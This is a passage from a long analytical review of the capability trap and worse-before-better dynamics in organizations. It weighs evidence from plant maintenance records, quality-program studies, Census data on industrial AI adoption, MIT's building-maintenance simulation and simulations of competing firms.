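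Promotion can make the error last even longer. In an organization with frequent crises, everyone can see who saved a late project, but it is hard to see who prevented a crisis. Repenning and Sterman argue that the rescuers rise to senior posts and then favor people like themselves. One project leader said of the culture of rewarding heroes, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." The argument is plausible, but the evidence consists of remarks like his. The researchers did not compare the careers of people who prevented crises with those of people who resolved them.

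### How much the two cases can show

Repenning and Sterman picked their two cases for extreme results, so they could not tell how many slow programs succeed or how many quick ones fail.

To limit the effects of hindsight, Repenning sent the written case histories to everyone he had interviewed and changed disputed facts only when further data could settle them. This check would catch a wrong date more easily than a mistaken story that everyone had come to share. The factories' production figures confirm the improvement independently of anyone's memory. There is weaker evidence of what the factory managers thought of their workers before the program. The managers said little about it, and the researchers relied on how the plants had measured and punished poor performance.

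Hardly any figures exist for the product development program. Repenning and Sterman reasonably attribute this to the same long delays that made the program fail, but the missing figures leave a gap in the evidence for the trap. The interviews show convincingly that deadlines crowded out the new methods, but not that the engineers' capability then fell and added to the pressure, which would complete the feedback loop.

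The programs differed in much more than delay. Factory staff received extensive training, while the engineers lacked usable computers and had no time for courses. Unused parts were visible around the factories, while the engineers had the harder job of designing a new product with untested technology. Bad leadership is a less likely explanation, since the same executive launched both programs and the one that failed followed the standard advice on organizational change more closely, although someone else ran the failed program from day to day.

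A comparison of two groups doing the same kind of work would rule out more of these explanations. *Capability erosion dynamics* (2016) comes closer to this by studying two software organizations whose capabilities diverged despite similar settings and technology.

The managers may also have been partly right. Engineers who disliked paperwork had a motive to say they had no time for it, and nobody measured how much slack they had. The long hours and inadequate computers make the engineers' account more credible, but we can't tell from the interviews how much of the failure came from lack of time and how much from reluctance.

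### Later reports from other fields

*The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference paper on public services by Landry and Sterman, makes the broadest claim for the trap. It proposes that the trap operates in infrastructure, foster care, health care, prisons and education. The Washington subway is one of the more persuasive examples. A former general manager recalled that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session would miss it because their managers thought they were needed for something more important. In 2015 federal inspectors found that the subway had missed scheduled maintenance or fallen behind on it. After two similar fires in little more than a year, the subway shut down for 29 hours in March 2016. Its managers then planned to close long stretches of track for weeks at a time to fit three years of maintenance into about one. Service would get worse before it was expected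 to improve, but the paper appeared too early to report whether it did improve.

Landry and Sterman warn that not every downward spiral is a capability trap. If passengers leave and a transit system raises fares to cover its fixed costs, more passengers may leave, even if maintenance is perfect. Landry and Sterman present their cases as hypotheses and say that no strong research has established how large the early loss would be, or how long it would last, in services such as foster care.

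They suggest that the United States pays for health care treatment at the expense of prevention. Yet in their own figures, it spends a larger share of national income on preventive care than every other rich country they selected except Canada. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the country spends comparatively little on social services, which also affect health. They may be right about social services, but if high and low spending on prevention both count in the theory's favor, the figures can't be used to test it.

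*How to Save a Leaky Ship* (Lyneis and Sterman, 2016) uses the trap to explain why organizations pass up environmental investments that would also save them money, drawing on a study of a large research university. According to Landry and Sterman's summary, simple steps such as cleaning ventilation systems and recalibrating their controls can save energy so quickly that there is often almost no early loss.

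More ambitious changes may depend on other organizations. Struben and Kapmeier (2023), in *From low-hanging fruit to high-impact sustainability transformations*, give the example of a company trying to revive night trains across Europe. It needs travelers to change their habits and national railways to cooperate on timetables and ticket sales. Such a firm could invest in its own skills and still wait years for a return. Struben and Kapmeier use their company examples to illustrate the theory and do not test it on them. They also list rival explanations for inaction, such as hidden costs, lack of capital and badly designed incentives, but argue that many organizations fail to act even when conditions are favorable.

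Repenning has since described the trap to a wider audience in *There's Got to Be a Better Way*, a 2025 book written with Donald Kieffer, whom he met at Harley-Davidson. He told Graban (2025), in *Why Leaders Get Trapped in Firefighting*, that "firefighting" was the everyday name for what his papers had called the capability trap, and that he had seen it in factories, product development, the oil and gas industry and health care. The book puts more of the blame on rigid plans. Repenning says a large organization typically spends six months negotiating a budget whose assumptions hold for about three months. After that, people work around the plan in private. MIT Sloan's *What is a firefighting trap?* explains that their undocumented fixes pile up until they cause new crises. Unlike the cause described in the 2002 paper, an outdated plan could start the spiral even if nobody had raised the target.

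Repenning, who has investigated accidents in the oil industry, thinks the problem is much worse there than in factories. He told Graban that profit margins in refining had been terrible for ten years before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and that every new plant manager had orders to cut costs. Because serious accidents are rare, a manager can neglect safety for a long time and see only the savings. In the MIT Sloan interview, Repenning also described refineries and similar plants whose staff began to report near misses more carefully. Their bosses saw ten times as many reports and thought safety had got worse, although actual accidents tend to fall as such reports rise.

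Repenning advises managers to start with a small part of an important problem, where they can make progress in 30 to 60 days. This shortens the wait for results, which fits the contrast between the two programs at the carmaker. His main example is the Broad Institute, a genetics research center whose sequencing laboratory adopted the method. Repenning and Kieffer write in *Introducing a better way of working* that people there no longer hide small crises and workarounds. In 2020 the institute became one of the largest Covid testing laboratories in the country within six months. Repenning partly credits its practice in solving small problems, but he also says that its staff are enormously talented and that he can't know how they would have done without the method.

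## Plant records and firm statistics: how large the early losses are

The engineers at the carmaker could describe the losses from their program, but nobody had measured them. Maintenance is better documented because plants keep their repair bills and log pump failures. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. Repenning and Sterman (2001) report that Du Pont spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the leaders, yet its uptime, the time its equipment could run, was 10 to 15 percent lower. It employed more maintenance workers relative to plant value than any of the others, and they still worked more overtime. It stocked too many spare parts but often paid extra to have critical ones rushed in.

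A company in the capability trap would look like this, but so might one with older plants or more corrosive chemicals, and we can't tell which by comparing firms at one moment. The more useful evidence comes from some Du Pont plants that changed their methods.

### Du Pont and the Manufacturing Game

Winston Ledet, an experienced Du Pont manager, led a team that built a computer model of plant maintenance. The model implied that planned maintenance would at first reduce uptime and raise costs, because mechanics had to keep repairing breakdowns while taking on the planned work.

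Building the model had changed the team's views, but thousands of people, from mechanics to regional vice-presidents, had to cooperate. Diagrams and demonstrations of the model made little impression on plant staff, so the team turned the model into the Manufacturing Game, in which players run a plant that starts with frequent breakdowns. Players in the role of operations manager often refuse to stop equipment for planned maintenance, as real operations managers do. Within a few hours, teams that keep cutting costs see their results improve and then decline, while teams that plan their maintenance go through worse-before-better. A mechanic who plays the plant manager may end up cutting the same maintenance he complains about losing at work.

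The game's designers built the early loss into it, so the game isn't evidence that the loss exists. They used it to prepare people for a bad start. At the Washington Works complex in West Virginia, staff played it during a two-day workshop and then drew up a plan for improving their own part of the plant. A plant usually needed several sessions before enough people were willing to act. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had taken part.

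Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. Starting from the same costs, a plant in the program would have ended up spending a quarter less than one outside it. The program concentrated on pumps, and the team tracked their mean time between failures, the average time a pump runs before it breaks down. Each time a plant's cumulative operating experience doubled, this measure rose by 12 percent in the program and 5 percent elsewhere. After three doublings, pumps would run 40 percent longer between failures in the program and 16 percent longer outside it.

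This comparison is better than a before-and-after record because all the plants belonged to the same company and went through the same years. But Repenning and Sterman don't say how plants came to join. If managers who already cared about reliability volunteered first, part of the gap would have appeared anyway. They also give no figures for the first months at these plants, so the records support the later gain but can't show how deep the early loss was or whether every plant had one.

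Washington Works raised its production capability by 20 percent and halved its delivery times with very little new equipment. Repenning and Sterman estimate that the company as a whole avoided more than $350 million a year in maintenance costs. A member of the modeling team had predicted that managers would take people off the program as soon as the problems subsided, and company-wide cost cuts soon reduced the staff available to spread it.

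Ledet retired early and took the game to other firms. Reliabilityweb's *The RELIABILITY Conference* dates his consulting business to 1993. In *Engaging the entire organization key to improving reliability*, Ledet (1999) advised plants to eliminate defects first, which reduces the workload and frees time for further improvement. That order should make the early loss smaller than if a plant began by adding planned maintenance to a full schedule. He was selling the game when he wrote this, so his account of its benefits needs support from other people's records.

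### The refinery at Lima

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, was one of Ledet's clients, and it is the only one of these maintenance cases in which the early loss was measured. The refinery had cut costs during the 1980s, and by the early 1990s it lagged well behind other American refineries. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a maintenance training supervisor and an engineer brought in the game, and 80 percent of the employees eventually took part. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent during the first six months. Managers had already experienced such a rise in the game, and they kept the program going.

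If a plant normally spends $1 million a month on maintenance, six months at 30 percent above normal cost it an extra $1.8 million. If spending then settles at 20 percent below normal, as it did on average in Du Pont's program, the plant recovers that money in nine months. Repenning and Sterman do not give Lima's later maintenance spending, so the same calculation isn't possible for the refinery.

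The refinery's reported mean time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Safety incidents fell by three quarters. The refinery burned off 0.35 percent of its hydrocarbons as waste, down from 1.5 percent, and earned 77 cents more per barrel of oil.

Most of these numbers come from Paul Monus, who worked on the program at Lima. He presented some at refiners' maintenance conferences in 1997 and 1998 and gave others to the researchers. He knew the plant well, but he was describing his own success. The pump figures start in 1991, three years before the game arrived, so part of the improvement may have come before it. Longer pump life and fewer failures are nearly the same measurement, since each changed by a factor of almost five, so they should not count as two separate successes.

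The financial summary is less reliable. It compares $43 million a year in new value with costs of $320,000 a year and gives the ratio as 143 to 1, but those figures give 134 to 1. The costs almost certainly leave out the early loss. A 30 percent increase in maintenance spending for six months would have cost more than $320,000 if the refinery normally spent more than about $2.1 million a year on maintenance.

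Much else changed at Lima during these years. In January 1996 BP announced that it wanted to sell the refinery, and it cut costs and staff further. A few months later it said it had found no buyer at a satisfactory price and would close the plant, which employed 450 people. Some left, and Ledet recalled that those who remained were there by choice and worked with a clearer purpose. Unlike most maintenance crews, they had a strong reason to make the refinery worth buying. In July 1998 the fuel company Clark USA agreed to pay $215 million for it. Better maintenance probably made the refinery more attractive, but the price also depended on what Clark expected to earn from selling fuel.

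One success at Lima involved almost no early loss. A team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team had known how to do this for eight years. Repenning and Sterman say only the belief that nobody had time for improvements had stopped them. A refinery with other projects like this one could use the savings to pay for much of its slower maintenance work as it went along.

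### Analog Devices: better quality and lower profits

In maintenance, the early loss is in the work itself, because equipment stands idle or repair bills rise. At Analog Devices, a computer chip maker, the work improved quickly but the company's finances deteriorated. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman investigated why in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (1994, revised 1997).

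The company began a Total Quality Management program in 1987 and hired Schneiderman to run it. He used his half-lives to set targets for each process. By July 1990 the results were excellent:

| Measure | 1987 | July 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per million products shipped | 500 | 50 |
| Deliveries on time | 70% | 96% |
| Usable share of chips made | 26% | 51% |
| Manufacturing time | 15 weeks | 8 weeks |

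Yet operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990, and the share price dropped from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990. A recession in the chip industry explains some of this, but Analog did worse than the industry as a whole.

Sterman and colleagues attribute much of the damage to different rates of improvement within the firm. Factory processes improved within months, while product development, with an improvement half-life of years, hardly improved. When the usable share of chips doubles, a factory needs to make only half as many in total to get the same number of good ones. Unless the firm can sell twice as many good chips, it has more workers and machines than it needs. New products could have created the extra demand, but they weren't arriving any faster, and a typical Analog product took six to eight years to reach peak sales. Idle capacity depressed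 profits, and investors and managers pressed for cuts.

In 1990 the company cut its workforce by nearly 12 percent, its first layoff, and moved about 150 jobs to Asia. One manager said people in one plant had been "working their tails off" for the program and then saw their operation go to the Philippines. Schneiderman recalled that the number of improvement teams had grown steadily until the layoff, and that afterward people did not want to improve themselves out of a job. By July 1992 on-time deliveries had slipped to 89 percent, and defects and the usable share of chips had stopped improving.

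Analog did not follow a worse-before-better path, because its capability rose from the start. The company lost money because it could not use the capability it had gained, and waiting would have helped only if sales had caught up. Operating profit recovered to $26 million in fiscal 1992, but by then Analog had laid people off, reorganized and bought a competitor, so the recovery can't be credited to the quality program. The layoff also damaged the program, which an ordinary early loss doesn't necessarily do.

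Managers could have avoided some of this without changing anything on the factory floor, for example by speeding up product development first or protecting jobs. But the explanation rests partly on a simulation of the company, and one firm in a recession cannot show how often successful programs cause such trouble.

### Quality programs at many firms

Other companies besides Analog improved their quality without improving their financial results. Sterman and colleagues cite a 1991 US General Accounting Office study of twenty finalists for the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, the federal prize for quality management. The finalists' quality had improved substantially, but their returns on assets and sales had barely changed. The Wallace Company won the award in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy protection the next year.

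Larger studies with longer follow-up gave more favorable results. In *The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance*, Easton and Jarrell (1998) examined 108 firms that had begun such programs between 1981 and 1991. They compared each firm with an estimate of how it would have done without the program. The adopters did better on both accounting measures and stock returns, and the firms with more advanced programs gained most. Because the sample was drawn from firms that adopted a program rather than firms that won a prize for one, it is less likely to consist only of successes. Still, a firm may have an advanced program because it was already doing well and could afford one.

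Two business professors, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, used quality award winners as examples of effective programs and matched them with similar firms. Their *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* covers the ten years from six years before a firm's first award to three years after it. Winners' operating income grew 107 percent more than the comparison firms' on average, but only 48 percent more at the median. A few very successful firms evidently raised the average, so the median better describes a typical winner.

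The years before the award matter most for measuring the early loss. Quality Digest describes a version of the research with nearly 600 winners, in which Hendricks and Singhal assumed that firms introduced their programs between six years and one year before the award. They found no significant difference in financial performance between winners and comparison firms during those years. Singhal had expected the winners to do worse because of what the programs cost. He suggested that they had found easy improvements that paid for the rest, or that the programs cost less than people believed. Over the next five years, operating income rose by 91 percent at the winners and 43 percent at the comparison firms. The pair's stock-market study, *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, shows a similar pattern, with no difference during the five years when firms introduced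 their programs and a lead of 38 to 46 percent for winners over the next five.

So the later gain appears here without a visible early loss. Several features of the research could have hidden one:

- Hendricks and Singhal counted back from the award to estimate when each program began. If a firm actually started earlier or later, its worst year could fall outside the period or get lost among better ones.
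- A comparison over five years can easily miss a loss that lasted six months, as Lima's rise in costs did.
- They measured income before depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. Winners increased their capital spending more than other firms did before the award, and this measure leaves that cost out.
- A firm that suffered a deep early loss and gave up would never have won an award.

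The last of these matters most for the capability trap, because the theory is about programs that people abandon. Data from award winners can show that patience paid off for firms that had it and succeeded, but not how many firms lost money early and quit, or what those firms would have earned if they had carried on.

The gains did take time. According to a summary of the research in Strategos' *TQM, Six Sigma & Lean; Do The Shareholders Benefit?*, most of the winners' lead over the stock market came in the third, fourth and fifth years after the programs had become effective. *Six Sigma, stock returns and operating performance*, a study of a later quality method at 108 of the largest American companies, found that the companies' stock returns took at least four years to beat those of matched firms. Repenning and Sterman would predict slow gains, but slow gains don't establish that there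 was an early loss.

Other researchers have disputed the gains themselves. The US Department of Commerce reported that the shares of Baldrige winners had returned 92 percent while the market returned 33 percent. *A Baldrige Portfolio* found that this advantage disappeared over a longer period. *Can winners be losers?* found that most large Japanese manufacturers that had won the Deming Prize, the country's best-known quality award, performed worse afterward. The paper suggests that competing for a prize can strain a firm's resources or narrow its attention too much. If so, an improvement program can add to the demands on overworked people, as it did for the carmaker's engineers.

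### The productivity J-curve

Economists found a similar pattern when they asked why new technologies often take years to show up in productivity statistics. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy and keep improving. To benefit from one, a firm must also retrain its staff, redesign its processes and reorganize its work. These changes take money and labor, but statisticians don't count most of what they produce as output.

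Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the production line. Recorded output falls to 90 units, so recorded productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new design is worth as much as the goods those ten would have made, the factory has produced as much as before. Later, the design lets 100 workers make 115 units a day. Statisticians record a 15 percent productivity gain over the starting point but don't count the design as an input. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later.

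On this account, part of the J-curve is measurement error. A plant manager with 100 orders to fill would still be ten short, so the early loss is real for anyone judged on shipments. A firm can also lose output without building anything in return, for instance when a new machine keeps stopping the line. Researchers need to look inside firms to separate the two kinds of loss, and American manufacturers' use of AI has given them a chance to do so.

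### Manufacturers that adopted AI

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on two datasets. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The manufacturers mostly used AI for prediction and control, such as cameras that spot faulty parts, software that forecasts sales and robots that adapt to their surroundings. The survey came before chatbots and other generative AI reached the market in late 2022.

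Their index of AI use combines answers about where a plant uses AI and which kinds. They report effects for an increase of one standard deviation in this index, a measure of how widely plants differ from the average. They estimated the early loss in three ways.

| What they compared | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants that used more and less AI in 2021, after adjusting for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | −1.3% |
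| The same firms in 2012 and 2017, on the assumption that almost none used AI in 2012 | about −2% |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the expertise | −44% |

The 44 percent loss is scaled up from a much smaller difference between plants. The survey asked managers what had kept them from using AI, and about 12 percent named a lack of expertise. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower after adjustments. McElheran and colleagues attribute that whole difference to the additional AI. Scaling it up to a full standard deviation of AI use gives a loss of 54 percent in output per worker, or 44 percent once they also account for equipment.

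This method is meant to correct for the possibility that well-run plants choose AI more often, which would hide some of its costs. But it magnifies any other difference between the two groups of plants about twelvefold. For example, managers may complain of missing expertise only if they have seriously considered AI, and such managers may run better plants. McElheran and colleagues checked for this problem in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. In those groups, the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity, which is reassuring. Even so, the estimate applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants that would not have used AI much without the expertise, and these plants had less of their information in digital form than most. The losses of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to manufacturers in general.

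The plants also changed in ways that measurement error would not explain. Those that used more AI had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Estimated profits fell by about $11 million a year for each standard deviation increase in AI use, as much as the average plant earned. However, this estimate comes from the same magnified comparison as the 44 percent figure.

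Almost all the loss was in plants at least 25 years old, and younger plants showed no clear loss. Among the older plants, those that used more AI made less use of established management practices, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this could account for roughly half the productivity lost in older plants. They inferred the change by comparing plants in a single year, so they did not observe any plant giving up the practices. If they are right, adopting AI reduced one kind of capability while adding another.

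Firms that were trying to enter new markets lost less, but those trying to grow by undercutting competitors on price did not. In companies with several plants, plants with little AI of their own seemed to benefit when sister plants used it, with output per worker about 40 percent higher by the magnified method. A company may therefore lose less than the records of its adopting plant suggest.

From 2017 to 2021, firms that had used more AI grew faster. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percent over the four years, revenue by 0.5 percent and output per worker by 0.3 percent. The youngest firms gained about 2 percent in output per worker. McElheran and colleagues interpret this growth as the rising part of the J-curve.

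Despite its faster growth, the average firm seems not to have made up most of its loss by 2021. In the same set of firms, one standard deviation more AI went with a 2.6 percent fall in sales between 2012 and 2017, and the extra revenue growth of 0.5 percent by 2021 would restore less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the two estimates adjust for different things. The growth figures also include only firms that survived until 2021, which McElheran and colleagues say probably makes the long-run results look better than they are. They also say that they could not determine when the gains overtook the losses.

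The abstract of the Census Bureau's earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* contained the phrase "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December 2025 abstract does not. McElheran and colleagues' study was on the program of an economics conference in July 2026, with the same main findings. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021 and that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This makes it less likely that the early losses appeared simply because struggling plants had turned to AI.

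### The same curve as a defense of AI

The worse-before-better curve gave managers at Du Pont and Lima a reason to protect maintenance despite the early losses it caused, and it gives managers in American manufacturing the same reason to keep adopting AI. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the early loss from AI as temporary and says that it helps explain why AI's economic effects have sometimes been disappointing. You On AI's *The Productivity J-Curve*, an anonymous guide for general readers, says more strongly that "the dip is not failure".

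An average across thousands of firms can't support such a general statement. Some of the losses in the Census data may have been failures rather than temporary dips, and a manager in the second bad year of an AI project can't tell from the average which kind she has. The worry about delegation also concerns the opposite path, better-before-worse. A firm could follow both paths, losing output while it rebuilds its processes around AI, then gaining for some years while its staff slowly forget how to do the work themselves. The Census data would show output in each of those years, but they don't measure what the workers could still do without AI.

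## Simulations fitted to data, and simulations of competition

Records from plants and firms show what happened under the policy managers chose. Researchers can estimate what another policy would have done to the same organization by fitting a simulation to its data. Lyneis and Sterman did this for the MIT campus to find out why the university had for decades passed up work on its buildings that would have saved more money than it cost.

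The usual explanations for such missed savings don't fit MIT well. A landlord may skimp on insulation because tenants pay for the heating, but MIT owns its buildings and pays its own bills. A company may lack capital or have to please shareholders every quarter, but MIT had a large endowment, an AAA credit rating and no shareholders.

### Maintenance by complaint

In 2007 MIT hired an engineering firm to inspect its buildings. The engineers found more than $1.4 billion of overdue repair and replacement work. Some buildings still had their original plumbing, wiring and steam pipes. The engineers listed about 6,700 items with their expected lifetimes and replacement costs, and Lyneis and Sterman used this list to simulate each of about 130 buildings. They also interviewed 30 people, from mechanics to finance administrators, and analyzed the maintenance department's work orders and each building's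 energy use.

The department had about 100 employees. From 2005 to 2007 they spent more than 85 percent of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. About 40 percent of their time went to urgent problems, though the recommended level is 10 percent or less. A manager said some equipment due for a weekly check was checked only once or twice a year. Mechanics would adjust a system until nobody complained, then leave for the next call. One of them kept finding systems that heated and cooled at the same time, which satisfied the occupants but wasted energy. People in overheated buildings opened the windows in winter.

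No single decision had caused this. A mechanic with more than 30 years at MIT couldn't think of a year without a budget squeeze. As early as 1917, its president wrote that MIT needed to learn from experience what maintaining its buildings really cost. Maintenance competed with laboratories, new faculty and student aid for money, and the harm from cutting it took years to appear.

### What the work orders and energy records show

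The simulation centers on a stock of defects, such as worn fan belts and leaking seals. Aging equipment adds to the stock, and so do breakdowns, because a pump that fails under load can break the pipes around it. Mechanics reduce the stock through repairs and planned maintenance. In words, the main equations are:

new repair requests = defects × chance that a defect causes a breakdown or complaint

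jobs finished = mechanics × hours worked × share of time on that kind of job × jobs per hour

jobs per hour = normal rate × (work pressure)^0.14

Work pressure is the number of hours needed to finish every job on schedule, divided by the hours available. Lyneis and Sterman estimated the exponent of 0.14 from the work orders, which means that mechanics close about 10 percent more jobs per hour when pressure doubles. The mechanics did not work significantly longer hours, and overtime was rare.

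Mechanics who close jobs faster may be cutting corners or wasting less time. Lyneis and Sterman interpret the extra speed as corner-cutting because the mechanics described leaving jobs half done. In the simulation, a hurried mechanic finds fewer defects and creates more of them, so cutting corners adds to later work.

The work orders also showed how strongly urgent jobs displaced planned ones. In 2005, planned maintenance took about 9 percent of the department's time. According to the fitted equations, if supervisors had scheduled twice as much planned maintenance without first reducing breakdowns, its share would have risen only to about 10 percent.

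Lyneis and Sterman tracked each building's use of steam, chilled water and electricity from 2000 to 2006, adjusting for weather and for lasting differences between buildings. Use of all three rose over time. They estimated that renewing every building and system would cut energy use per square foot from 2005 levels by 55 percent for chilled water, 41 percent for steam and 23 percent for electricity.

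These estimates use elapsed time as a measure of aging, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed on campus in those years. Lyneis and Sterman acknowledge this for electricity use, which rose partly because people plugged in more devices. Those devices also give off heat, so they may explain some of the extra cooling.

### Short surges and lasting programs

Lyneis and Sterman ran the simulation from 2005 to 2030. If MIT kept its old policy, it would spend $19 million a year on renewing buildings and, at first, about $15 million a year on maintenance. By 2030 it would need twice as many maintenance staff and still have two and a half times as many defects. They compared this with three ways of spending more from 2010.

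| Policy | Planned share of maintenance time | Repair backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 3.4% by 2030 | 5.6 times the 2005 level by 2030 |
| $5 million a year more for maintenance, for five years | Nearly 30% during the surge, then falls back | Keeps growing |
| $150 million a year for renewal, for five years | Peaks at 13%, then falls back | Shrinks during the surge, then grows again |
| $150 million a year for renewal, through 2030 | Starts to rise in 2016 and reaches 42% by 2030 | 29% of the 2010 level by 2030 |

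With the maintenance surge, mechanics had time to find and fix more faults, but old roofs and pipes kept producing new ones. The renewal surge cost $750 million and replaced many of the worst parts. But so much of the campus was still in poor condition that mechanics kept spending most of their time on breakdowns. When the money ran out, the decline resumed. Extra maintenance alone could have got MIT out of the trap, but only at a cost of at least $15 million a year until 2030, for a total of at least $300 million.

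In its fifth year, the renewal surge would have looked like a success, since the backlog, the number of defects and energy use were all falling. At the same stage, the lasting program would have seemed to change little in the maintenance department, because planned work did not start to increase until the sixth year.

Lyneis and Sterman then added further measures to the lasting renewal program and calculated its net present value. This measure adds up all future gains and costs but counts later ones for less, because money available now can earn interest. At their rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar in ten years counts as 61 cents.

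| Added to lasting renewal | Net present value | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year maintenance surge | −$2.9 million | Not before 2030 |
| The surge, plus more efficient equipment than the building code requires | $58.5 million | 12 years |
| The surge and efficient equipment, with energy savings reinvested until 2020 | $98.5 million | 16 years |

The small maintenance surge did not recover its cost even when combined with lasting renewal. The profit came from the energy savings, and MIT gained most by reinvesting them, three quarters in maintenance and one quarter in efficiency. Planned work would then take up more than 70 percent of maintenance time by 2017. But the early loss would be deeper and last longer, because money that could have gone to teaching or research would go back into the buildings. Administrators who start a program that takes 16 years to pay back may well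 leave before it does.

Reinvestment raised the total gain but barely changed the return on each dollar. The program returned $1.73 per dollar of cost with reinvestment and $1.70 without it, both in present value. The gain grew because MIT invested about $135 million instead of $84 million.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. The program with reinvestment gains $284 million at 3 percent a year, but only $7.5 million at 9 percent. The result is less sensitive to energy prices. If they are 20 percent lower, the program still gains about $61 million.

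All of these values compare a program to lasting renewal alone, so they don't show whether the renewal was worth $3 billion. By 2030 the renewal would cost about $2.6 billion more than the old policy, but it would leave a backlog $2.9 billion smaller, save energy and prevent damage. However, a university that delays replacing a roof can earn interest on the money.

### What MIT did

Starting in 2010, MIT issued $1.3 billion in bonds for renewal and energy efficiency, at an average interest rate of about 5 percent. It planned to raise spending on the campus, including new construction, to $200 million a year and to eliminate the backlog. Dedicated teams began planned maintenance in key areas. Lyneis and Sterman say that their study, which they started in 2007, contributed to these changes.

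Some savings came quickly. In the biology building, the controls had drifted until they were heating and cooling the building at the same time. Correcting this, along with basic cleaning and repairs, cost about $150,000 and saved about $360,000 a year, paying for itself in five months. A $13 million program with the local electric utility beat its targets in each of its three years and saved $4.4 million a year.

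These savings are real, but they do not test the main prediction. Lyneis and Sterman say that the biology building had essentially no early loss, whereas the simulation predicts years of heavy spending before the maintenance department escapes the trap. Their account of the campus ends in 2015, the last year of the simulated surges, while the simulated benefits run to 2030. They write that the ultimate test is whether performance improves over the long term.

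Lyneis and Sterman fitted separate parts of the model to MIT's records, including how mechanics divided their time and how fast energy use rose. The tipping point results from combining those parts, and nobody observed the campus crossing it. The study covers only MIT and received funding from MIT's business school, where Sterman is a professor. Its estimates are probably too low, because they include only savings on energy and maintenance and leave out any benefit to health, safety or research.

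### When a firm must pay for its own growth

MIT could borrow to get through the early loss, but a firm that can invest only what it earns has less to invest the month after its output drops. In *Why myopic policies persist?*, Rahmandad examined how this constraint changes the best policy. He published a later version of the study as *Impact of Growth Opportunities and Competition on Firm-Level Capability Development Trade-offs* (2012).

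His imaginary firm makes electronic equipment. Each month it divides its investment between production, which brings in revenue fairly soon, and product development, which makes later investment in production more effective. The firm's abilities in both areas fade, with an average life of ten months. The firm can also manage without a development department, for instance by buying a small company that has a new product.

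Rahmandad first kept the budget fixed at $1 million a month. If f is the share that goes to development, his equations and numbers give:

long-run monthly profit = $1.5 million × (1 − f) × E − $3 million

E, the effectiveness of investment in production, is the larger of 2.5 and 1.2 × ln(100f), where ln is the natural logarithm. The firm achieves 2.5 without its own development department.

| Share for development | Long-run monthly profit |
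|---|---|
| 0% | $750,000 |
| 5% | $562,500 |
| 10% | $730,000 |
| 24% | $1,348,000 |
| 35% | $1,160,000 |

The best share is 24 percent, but a firm that raises its share from zero to 5 percent loses money permanently because it pays for a development department too weak to be useful. Even at 10 percent, it does slightly worse than at zero. A manager who tried a small program and canceled it when profits fell would have made the right decision, although a larger program would have been profitable.

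A firm that devotes too large a share of its resources to development is also right to cut it. Rahmandad compared a firm that raised its share from 15 to 25 percent with one that lowered its share from 35 to 25 percent. Both achieved almost the same improvement. The firm that raised its share waited about 20 months for profits to return to their old level. The other firm's profits jumped at once, then fell part of the way back. Its managers could easily conclude that cutting development always raises profits, and cut too far the next time.

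Managers who learn by trial and error face the same danger. *Which Capabilities to Build?*, a set of slides on this research, describes a simple learning rule in which managers change the share, watch the results for a while and use them to decide the next change. If recovery took 20 months, managers who watched for only a year would reverse a good change before they saw its benefits.

Rahmandad then let the budget depend on earnings, so that the firm invested a fixed fraction of its revenue after operating costs. The best share for development fell from 24 percent to 9 percent. Investment in production soon raises revenue, part of which the firm can reinvest in both production and development. Investment in development also raises revenue, but later, which leaves less time to reinvest it.

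A firm that spent nothing on development grew fastest for the first eight months, but after about ten months a firm that spent 10 percent had overtaken it. The successful firms still grew from the start, though at first more slowly than their rivals. In these simulations Rahmandad found no case in which a firm gained by letting its performance drop first. Any drop reduced investment, which reduced capability and then performance again, and the firm never recovered. He expected worse-before-better dynamics to return where budgets depend only weakly on results.

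### When rivals take the customers

Competition shifted the best policy further toward the short term. Rahmandad simulated 101 firms competing in a market of fixed size, each devoting a different share of its resources to development, from zero to 100 percent. After five months, the firm that spent nothing on development had the highest sales. After about 40 months, the firm that spent 9 percent was ahead, and it eventually drove out all the others.

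That firm had the advantage of taking customers from many badly run rivals while it built up its ability to develop products. When Rahmandad left only six firms, which spent 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 percent on development, the 9 percent firm lost. The 3 percent firm won, but it needed more than 40 months to overtake the one that spent nothing. With only two firms, the one that spent less on development always won.

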